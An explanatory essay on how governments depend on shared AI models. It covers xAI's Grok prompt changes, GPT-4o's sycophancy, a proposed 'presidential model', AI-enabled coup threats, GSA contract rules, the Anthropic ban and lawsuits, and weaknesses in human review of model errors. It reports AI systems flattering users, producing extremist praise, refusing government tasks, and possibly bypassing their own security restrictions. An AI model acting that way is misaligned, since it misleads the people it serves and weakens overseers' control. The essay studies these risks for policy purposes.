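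These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the model that had restored old instructions. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. The update was live for about 16 hours. xAI also removed a line from its published prompt that had encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them well. Less than a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

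In all three cases, xAI is the only source for who made the change and why. Outsiders could see what Grok wrote, and sometimes its instructions, but they could not check the company's account of what its staff did.

### GPT-4o and the limits of these examples

A change in training, not a prompt, made OpenAI's GPT-4o over-agreeable. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because automated tests looked good and users who tried the model seemed to like it. Within two days, people were posting examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day. Editing the prompt was the company's fastest way to change the behaviour of a product with about 500 million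 weekly users.

These were consumer products with public faults. Anyone on X could see that Grok had answered a question about baseball with a remark about South Africa. But a benefits claimant normally sees only her own decision letter, and a refusal on the grounds that "the medical evidence does not support the reported level of pain" would look normal. As with a faulty update, it might take weeks to distinguish a slight fall in the approval rate from chance.

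The examples also include only changes that people caught. They show that one edit can reach every user within hours, but we can't tell from them how often companies make subtler changes that nobody notices.

### Rozenshtein's presidential model

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks a president could use this power deliberately. His paper *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) starts from the *unitary executive* theory, which is gaining ground at the US Supreme Court. The theory holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it.

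In practice, no president can supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein, who once worked at the Justice Department, says that civil servants can delay an instruction, misread it or never learn what the president wants.

He argues that AI could remove this limit in the following steps:

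1. Developers train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Rozenshtein calls it "TrumpGPT".
2. Agencies run memos, agendas and recommendations through the model to check that they fit the president's wishes.
3. The model predicts the president's opinion on matters he has never considered, such as organic food labels.
4. White House staff show the president a sample of these predictions and use his corrections to keep the model accurate.

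In a recorded conversation, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein about this idea and drew out that it would affect individual cases as well as policy memos. Rozenshtein estimated that 99% of the executive branch's actions are decisions on particular people and cases, such as social security and immigration claims. He said it would not be difficult to put every asylum application through a scoring model, which one president could tune to refuse everyone and the next to approve almost everyone. The immigration courts took years to get close to refusing everyone.

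Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants. Trump's wishes change, and Goldsmith was unsure whether a model would have predicted Trump's view of a second military strike on a suspected drug boat. He also thought that deliberation between agencies brings out facts the president didn't know, and that the government lacked the competence to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein replied that the model only had to reflect the president's wishes better than the current chain of officials does. He said that even a 10% increase in presidential power would be a very big change.

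He conceded that famous decisions are the weakest case for his argument, because the people around the president already pay close attention to them. The argument is much stronger for benefit claims, and it needs less technology there. One sentence in a prompt might be enough to make disability decisions stricter, without anyone having to reproduce a president's mind.

There is little evidence that any administration has begun to do this. In his lecture, Rozenshtein said that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, had used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. In the later conversation, he said he did not know how far DOGE had got with such work.

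### DiNapoli's adviser in the Oval Office

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, agrees that AI could concentrate presidential power but expects the larger change to come from information flowing up to the president. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, imagines a single model that advises the president directly, perhaps with a central interface connected to separate AI agents for subjects such as defence, diplomacy and the economy, each with its own data. If the agents can't read one another's files, a fact one invents is less likely to mislead the others. They could still make the same errors if they all ran on the same weights.

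Such a model would make few decisions itself, but it would influence orders that every agency had to carry out. If it flattered its user as GPT-4o did, it could create what DiNapoli calls "a dangerous echo chamber at the highest level of government".

Few current rules would restrain the president's model. Most limits on government AI come from presidential orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. The Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep some of the president's questions and the model's answers, and DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to pay for a model that did not save them. He calls the model inevitable because company executives and the president's own subordinates already use AI. This is a forecast about how presidents will behave, and he offers no evidence that anyone is building one.

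### When a leader no longer needs officials to agree

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to help, or at least not to resist. They need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. If AI systems can do those jobs, soldiers and officials can no longer check a small group's power by refusing to cooperate. The report also warns that someone could secretly build loyalty to one person into AI systems that the whole government then adopts.

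Davidson and his co-authors were writing about far more capable systems, but part of their argument also applies to an assistant that drafts benefit decisions. An agency that replaces a thousand examiners with a model loses people who might have objected to an unlawful rule, even if nobody is planning a coup.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes the checks on unlawful action that the government would lose by replacing employees with AI. US law protects employees who refuse to break the law, and a later administration could prosecute those who carry out a criminal order. A model has no job to protect and cannot be imprisoned. Employees also leak, and the public learned of the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because individuals spoke up. Finally, a fast system might finish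 an unlawful action before a judge could stop it, leaving the victims to seek compensation afterwards.

A model could also refuse. Vendors train their models to decline some requests, and under *law-following AI*, a proposal O'Keefe has worked on, they would train them to refuse illegal ones. But the vendor can change that training, and so can anyone who has the weights. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped the government from using Llama, because its weights are public.

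The argument may also rest on too generous a view of human officials. Internal warnings did not stop Robodebt or the Dutch repayment demands, although they left evidence that investigators could use later.

O'Keefe and his co-authors pose research questions and do not report findings. They ask whether government AI could automatically comply with court orders or report abuses to Congress, and when human delay is worth accepting. None of them wants to keep AI out of government, and some think it should have a large role.

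### The case for letting elected leaders use it

Goldsmith made the opposing case: "The president's elected; the bureaucracy isn't." Voters choose a president, or a parliament that chooses ministers, partly to change how the government works, so an official who delays a lawful policy because he dislikes it is overruling the voters.

That official may also be protecting a bad rule. Suppose a new government wants examiners to believe claimants who report pain that no scan explains, but some examiners who have refused such claims for twenty years keep refusing them. A change to a shared prompt could help those claimants the next morning. A willing department could also use the shared model to apply a court or tribunal ruling to everyone, whereas the Australian tribunal's rulings against income averaging helped only the people who had appealed.

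The Supreme Court has stressed that only the president and vice-president are elected by the whole nation. Rozenshtein accepts that, by this reasoning, a model that applied the president's wishes to every decision might seem the most democratic arrangement. He thinks the reasoning is poor. He finds it plausible that the public's will instead emerges from a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service. He also suggests imagining a president from the other party with the same power.

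Goldsmith asked why this would be dictatorship if the president is elected and the model obeys the law. Rozenshtein replied that nobody knows how to make a model follow the law reliably, or whether Congress would require it. An unlawful instruction in the prompt would reach every office as quickly as a lawful one.

Supporters can also argue that a written instruction is easier to inspect than informal pressure. When a government dismisses lenient immigration judges, it doesn't have to tell the others to deny more claims. If they then become stricter, nobody can prove that fear was the reason. If the government instead put an instruction to deny more claims in a model's system prompt, a court could read it. Users caught xAI's February edit because they could see the prompt.

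Inspection works only if an outsider can obtain the prompt and knows that it is the one in use. Even then, an instruction to "give appropriate weight to objective evidence" could lead a model to refuse many claimants with back pain, though it sounds harmless. To detect this, an inspector would have to run the same old files with and without the instruction and compare the results. With a fine-tuned model, there may be no instruction to remove, so the inspector would need the earlier weights.

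### What the US government asks of the models it buys

In July 2025, Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma and offers none from the political right. Developers may still build in a partisan judgment if the user asks for it or can readily see it.

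A few weeks later, GSA added three vendors' models to its purchasing schedule. Its purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, said the agency wanted truthfulness, accuracy and "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts. It also told them to collect documents from vendors about how their models work, but normally not to demand the weights.

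GSA then wrote a standard contract clause and revised it twice. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March, during the administration's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. It would have given agencies a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred a model from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain a model to comply, so the ban was aimed at layers such as prompts and filters. Vendors would also have had to try to implement AI directives from the president's budget office when the government asked during the contract. A single directive could therefore have reached every vendor with the clause in its contract.

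*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that GSA dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June. But GSA also made the neutrality rule stricter and listed the places where a vendor might hide an ideology, including training data, fine-tuning, reference documents and system prompts. It issued the final clause in September 2026, and the clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on October 19.

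| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contract involves AI | A language model processes government data | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure a neutral, nonpartisan model | A duty to ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
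| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's costs if the government ends the contract for cause | Reasonable costs of removing the model, for breaches of neutrality | The same, up to a limit set for each contract | Up to 25% of the order's value |

Much of the criticism concerned the word "ideological". The law firm Baker Botts objected in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the March draft gave no standard for separating ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. If a vendor tested whether its model treated demographic groups differently, the government might regard the tests as ideological. That would be a serious problem for benefit decisions, because such tests are one of the few ways to find out whether a model is failing a particular group. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement,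 which represents contractors, objected to the June draft because companies using someone else's model could not "guarantee model neutrality", Will reported.

The final version removed most of the disputed wording. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She said the changes reflected how unworkable the order's requirement was, though GSA could not repeal the order. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the clause a significant improvement. GSA said it had worked closely with the people who commented.

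### What the final clause does and does not let officials demand

Officials can test a model at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. They can ask for documents about the model, including some tied to the "unbiased AI principles" that GSA cut from the main duty. The vendor must give them commercially reasonable ways to oversee and trace the model's work. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says this means a summary of the steps the system records, not an explanation of its internal reasoning. The summary might show that the model looked up a medical report, but not why it gave the report little weight.

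The clause does not entitle an official to order a partisan answer. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), which compares the final version with June's, does not report that GSA brought back the ban on refusals. But officials can still apply pressure, because they decide what counts as ideological content in their tests and can suspend a model without waiting for a performance problem. Anex-Ries warned that an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but feared that an agency might label content it disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor.

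The clause offers limited protection against a sudden change like those at xAI. Vendors must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If a change materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful, vendors have seven days to tell the government. Grok's July instructions were live for 16 hours. A system that sent 20,000 notices a week, as Robodebt reportedly could, might send that many before the vendor had to report the change.

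The vendor owes these duties to the government. Legal 500 notes that the clause governs the delivery of AI models, not their use, so it does little to restrain an agency that writes a partisan instruction into its own system prompt. Other laws might forbid the instruction, but someone would have to discover it first, and the vendor would find that difficult. GSA's March draft treated the government's system prompts as government data, which vendors had to protect and which their staff could read only when strictly necessary. The final clause also restricts access to government data. This protects claimants' medical records from the vendor's staff, but it probably also makes it harder for those staff to discover that an agency has told the model to refuse those claimants.

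## When every agency loses a model at once

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, including Claude. His dispute with the company was about military uses of the model, but the order also covered civilian agencies such as NASA and the Treasury. Some offices stopped using Claude within days, while the Pentagon took more than seven months to announce that it had stopped. These differences are the best evidence so far of how hard it is for an agency to give up a model.

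### The quarrel over lawful uses

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and six months later demanded it for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

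The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already ruled out both uses. He objected to giving a vendor a say. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports the Pentagon's position that both categories have many grey areas and that it could not argue over individual cases with a private company. Michael said the military should not have to call Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission to shoot down a swarm of enemy drones.

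According to MeriTalk, Amodei accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions. But he said today's AI was not reliable enough for some uses and that other uses could undermine democratic values.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's wording. Anthropic refused on February 26, and Trump announced the ban on Truth Social, giving some agencies six months to phase out the products. Hegseth then called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses for companies from hostile countries, and told military contractors to end all business with it.

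That same day, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not release the contract, so outsiders could not compare its terms with the ones Anthropic had wanted.

### Which agencies could switch

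GSA immediately began removing Claude from USAi and from its purchasing schedule. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, told them it was "disabling enterprise Claude", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Neither agency was involved in the dispute about weapons and surveillance.

FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes how several agencies responded over the next few days:

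| Agency | What staff used Claude for | What happened after the order |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot for summaries, drafts and translation | Switched to an OpenAI model |
| Treasury | Mostly coding, by about 100 engineers | Engineers moved to OpenAI and Google tools and began testing Grok |
| Health and Human Services | A general assistant available to all staff | Switched off while the department waited for guidance |
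| Office of Personnel Management | Early trials of summarising, drafting and decision support | Stopped shortly after the announcement |
| NASA | A pilot chatbot and a planned one | Promised to meet the six-month deadline, with no clear substitute |

The State Department had built StateChat, which had thousands of users, to work with more than one model. The department told staff in an internal memo that StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", NDTV Profit (2026) reported, citing Reuters. A source familiar with the system told FedScoop that the ban had vindicated the decision to use several models.

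Treasury said its engineers' move "proceeded easily". Coding is probably one of the easier jobs to transfer, because an engineer can run the new model's code to see whether it works. A disability examiner can't test a draft decision that way. If StateChat had drafted decisions on benefit claims, the switch to GPT-4.1, which scored poorly in Posner and Saran's experiment, might have changed who got a benefit without interrupting the drafting.

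NASA's two chatbots each relied on a single version of Claude, and FedScoop could not establish whether either had a backup model. NASA had little to lose, since one chatbot was still a pilot and the other was only planned.

Other software at the health department might also have run on Claude. Three days after the ban, the department told its divisions' technology chiefs to work out what depended on Anthropic and what could replace it, but not to change anything yet. Other agencies probably had the same problem. FedScoop checked 20 agencies' public lists of AI uses and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's list did not mention Claude. Veterans Affairs got Claude from a contractor, which accessed it through Amazon's cloud.

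Most known civilian uses involved coding, drafting and summarising. None of the agencies in the table is known to have used Claude to decide anyone's benefits, so claimants were unlikely to notice its removal. The ban therefore tested how well agencies could do without an office tool, and they managed fairly well.

The test was also short. On March 26, less than a month after the order, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the ban, so civilian agencies could use Claude again long before their six months ran out. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

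### The Pentagon's slower exit

The Pentagon found it much harder to remove Claude. Anthropic had been the first advanced AI company cleared for classified work, and xAI became the second only in the week of the ban. The day after the ban, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in its operations there. In mid-March the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

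Claude was also part of Maven, the Pentagon's main system for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline, sources said that officials used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible military targets. This was a serious exception to the general pattern of coding and drafting, because mistakes could kill people.

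Maven was not easy to change, even though it had more than one model. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools were "not just plug and play". StateChat also relied on Palantir technology, but it mainly produced text for staff to read. Claude's output in Maven fed into other military work, so staff who replaced Claude there probably had to check more than whether the new model could write a good summary.

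The Pentagon's own account of its progress changed several times:

| Date in 2026 | What the Pentagon ordered or claimed |
|---|---|
| March 6 | All Anthropic products must go within 180 days |
| September 10 | 90% of classified AI work has moved away from Anthropic |
| October 5 | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |
| November 20 | It does not use Claude for "war activities" or for uses Anthropic prohibits |

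The 180 days ran out in early September, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives September 30 as the department's deadline. Michael gave the 90% figure, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

The department made its October statement in reply to the BBC, which had asked about Claude after several people said the department still used it widely. They included former defence officials and contractors, some of whom spoke anonymously. They said staff had used Claude as recently as the previous week for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the last users stopped that week, but the department did not explain how or when it had stopped using Claude.

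Michael's November answer was narrower. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a television interviewer asked him whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, and he listed activities for which it did not. His answer left open whether staff still used it for something else, such as office work.

The ban also affected private companies. An investor told CNBC that ten of his firm's defence start-ups had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

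### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws to label the company a supply chain risk. One, at issue in San Francisco, concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, at issue in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, covers manipulation by "any person".

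Lin's final ruling, on August 27, permanently blocked the government-wide ban. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it proper notice, and that Hegseth had not followed the required process. Anthropic lost on some points, including its claim that the order violated the separation of powers.

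Administration officials then gave conflicting accounts of the company's status. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". A day later, Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. It therefore treated a vendor's ordinary control of weights and updates as a security risk, even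 without any sign that the vendor meant harm.

The majority also decided that the label was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements about AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

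Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and contracts while other agencies can use it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed it on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse predicts that the full court will probably hear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

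The San Francisco court acted quickly by legal standards, but agencies began switching Claude off within hours of Trump's post. They had stopped using it weeks before the first ruling and six months before Lin finally decided that the ban was unlawful.

### Two models withdrawn from everyone

In June 2026, the U.S. government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said they might bypass their own security restrictions and so endanger national security. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* on June 13. The government lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with the company.

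This second withdrawal reached further than the February ban. An agency that used Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5 as its backup would have lost both at once. A model from another vendor would have been a better backup, since the controls applied only to Anthropic's products.

Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, also lost access to Mythos 5 that month. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it had reportedly been using an earlier Mythos model since at least April, even though Hegseth had already labelled Anthropic a risk. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, linked the loss to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so it may have had a different cause from the general suspension. Mythos is particularly good at finding and fixing security flaws in software, and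 the NSA's allies were warning at the time that AI could soon speed up cyberattacks.

A few weeks without a model could do much more damage in a benefits office that relies on it. Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year, or about 19,000 a week. It once employed 1,000 examiners, but now a model drafts the decisions and 200 people check them. If the model disappears and those 200 work at the old pace, they can decide about 3,800 claims a week. After three weeks, about 46,000 people are waiting for decisions they would otherwise have had. The agency could avoid the backlog by switching to another model, but only if it had already tested one on its own claims.

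### Refusing a customer and banning a vendor

Anthropic could withhold certain uses of Claude from every military office at once, and President Trump could withhold Claude from every agency.

The Pentagon had reason to worry about Anthropic's power. Amodei is not elected, and if every military system ran on Claude, his company's terms would limit what the armed forces could do with AI. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates too much uncertainty when its product is critical to military operations.

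But a vendor's refusal can also protect the public, especially where models have replaced officials who might have refused an improper order. Lin thinks Trump meant the ban partly to punish such a refusal.

An agency that keeps a second model ready is harder to disrupt, but also harder for a vendor to restrain. The State Department could lose Claude without losing StateChat. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI on the day it banned Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal could not prevent the uses it feared unless other vendors also refused them.

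The legal dispute could reduce the variety among the models agencies use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the supply chain law against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way. Vendors that fear the same treatment might drop their restrictions before anyone asks them to. An agency could then buy models from four companies and find that none would refuse an instruction that Anthropic once would have refused.

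## Why reviewers, auditors and appeals can miss a shared error

If no vendor's model would refuse an improper instruction, claimants depend on people to notice its effects. Suppose a shared model has begun to underrate back pain, by accident or on purpose, and drafts a refusal of the warehouse worker's claim. An official signs it, an auditor may sample it, and she can take it to an appeal body, an ombudsman or a court. All of them are most likely to spot a problem when two people have judged the same case differently, which happens less often when those people use the same model.

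### The official who signs

The official can catch the error if the draft conflicts with the medical file or with the decision she would have made. But if she reads the draft first, she may never form her own opinion. If the same model also summarised the file, the summary may understate the pain too.

Many laws rely on human reviewers anyway. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but an agency can get around that restriction by having someone sign each decision. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful".

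Green then reviewed the research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they really were. Explaining an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced people's deference but did not remove it.

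Other evidence suggests that officials do not simply defer to algorithms. Green also cites American judges who often overrode risk scores, usually to detain defendants whose scores favored release, and child welfare staff who corrected many of their tool's errors. Snow interviewed front-line officials for *From satisficing to artificing*. Most described combining an algorithm's advice with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews may understate deference, though, because people do not always notice when advice has influenced them.

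People may also accept advice selectively. In two experiments, researchers gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If officials behave the same way, they will catch some of a model's errors but approve those that match their own prejudices. For example, officials who underrate claimants who write clumsy English might offer little resistance to a model with the same bias.

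None of that research tested language models, which can argue for a wrong answer and cite sources for it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how answers with cited sources affected 46 doctors, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The model raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

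In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the cases with convincing sources may have been harder. But the doctors were reasonable to take the sources seriously, because the model was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors rating an answer thought a source supported it, and 66% of the time otherwise.

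A shared reference document could mislead everyone in a benefits office in this way. If a contractor loads an outdated manual, the model can cite a real paragraph that supports the refusal, and an official who checks the citation will find it accurate. Unlike many officials, the doctors also had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which Green notes can improve people's use of algorithms.

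Good writing can hide errors as well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, the models tested on the Polish appeal chamber's exam did exceptionally well on style, but none wrote a consistent judgment grounded in the right law. Some cited statutes that do not exist. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people tolerate such errors partly because the wording is plausible and partly because checking takes effort. An official who usually spots weak decisions by their muddled reasoning would no longer have that clue.

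### The internal auditor

An auditor can check an agency's decisions by deciding a sample of claims again and comparing the results. If a model wrongly refused 30 of every 1,000 claimants, an auditor who worked from the original files and made no mistakes would find all 30. If she used the same model and rejected its wrong answers only about a third of the time, as the doctors did when a source seemed to support the wrong answer, she would find about ten. The agency would report an error rate of 1% when the real rate was 3%. If it gave the model to its examiners and auditors at the same time, its reported error rate could fall while its real error rate rose.

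Comparing approval rates between offices also becomes less useful when the same model drafts their decisions. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous cases. If 200 files contain conflicting medical reports and the model recommends refusing them all, an auditor should have people decide some of the cases without seeing the model's drafts.

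### What appeals reveal

Appeals bring in people from outside the agency, but only in the cases that claimants choose to contest. Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of long-term disability, shows how few that can be. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions made in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025. For every 1,000 decisions, the figures work out roughly as follows:

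| What happened by March 2026 | Per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| The claimant asked for a reconsideration | 200 |
| DWP changed the award after reconsidering | 30 |
| The claimant lodged an appeal | 70 |
| DWP gave way before the hearing | 13 |
| The tribunal overturned the decision at a hearing | 30 |

The tribunal overturned 65% of the Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decisions it heard, but those overturned decisions were only 3% of all PIP decisions. In November 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked how many PIP assessments tribunals overturn. The government answered 3%, for a slightly later period (UK Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment*, 2026). A critic could have given a figure close to 65% by counting only the decisions that tribunals heard.

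Neither percentage measures how often DWP is wrong. The 65% covers only people who persisted through a reconsideration and an appeal, and they probably had stronger cases than most. The 3% leaves out every wrong decision that nobody took to a hearing. Tribunals may also hear evidence that the original official never had, so a reversal does not prove the official made a mistake. Hardly anyone appeals against an overly generous award, so a model that overpaid people would produce almost no appeals.

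The people a model fails may be the least likely to appeal. Claimants in research by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) wanted clearer communication, an online way to ask for a reconsideration, and to have the form enclosed with the decision letter. If a model refused a claimant because of her clumsy English, she would have to write to DWP again to challenge the refusal.

Suppose a fault in a shared model led to 2,000 wrongful refusals among the roughly 720,000 initial PIP decisions made in a year. If 15% of those claimants appealed, about the rate DWP figures imply if only refused claimants appeal, there would be 300 appeals, and about 200 would reach a hearing. The tribunal decides about 33,000 PIP appeals a year, so even if it overturned all 200 refusals, its reversal rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. A judge who heard 300 PIP appeals a year would see about two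 of the 200, and might reasonably treat each as an ordinary mistake.

The reversal rate normally moves much more than that. Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years* reports that claimants won 63% of PIP appeals in the third quarter of 2025, about five points fewer than before. The number of people waiting for a hearing had almost quadrupled in four years, so the tribunal might not hear a case affected by a new fault until thousands more people had been refused.

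A larger common cause can show up in the totals. In July 2021, the share of reconsiderations that changed an award jumped. DWP traced this mainly to changes to the deadline for returning a form, which had led to automatic refusals for people who missed it. It could explain the jump because it knew about the deadlines and could see all the cases together.

LBC's *PIP claims balloon to record high* (2026) reports that DWP granted 46.4% of new claims in July 2024 but only 35.8% in July 2026. The totals alone don't explain the fall, which could come from different applicants, a change in practice or a shared error. Nothing suggests that an AI model caused it. A tribunal judge who hears one appeal at a time would not learn from her cases that the rate had fallen, or why.

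If DWP used one model for both first decisions and reconsiderations, the share of reconsiderations that change an award would probably drop, and managers could easily take the drop as proof that first decisions had improved.

### Ombudsmen, inspectors general and courts

An ombudsman can spot a pattern more easily than a tribunal can, by comparing similar complaints from different offices. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US departments, can also examine cases that nobody complained about. But both may depend on the agency to tell them how its system works, as Australia's ombudsman did with Robodebt. If they also use the agency's model to sort complaints or summarise files, the model may dismiss the strongest complaints for the same reason it refused the claims.

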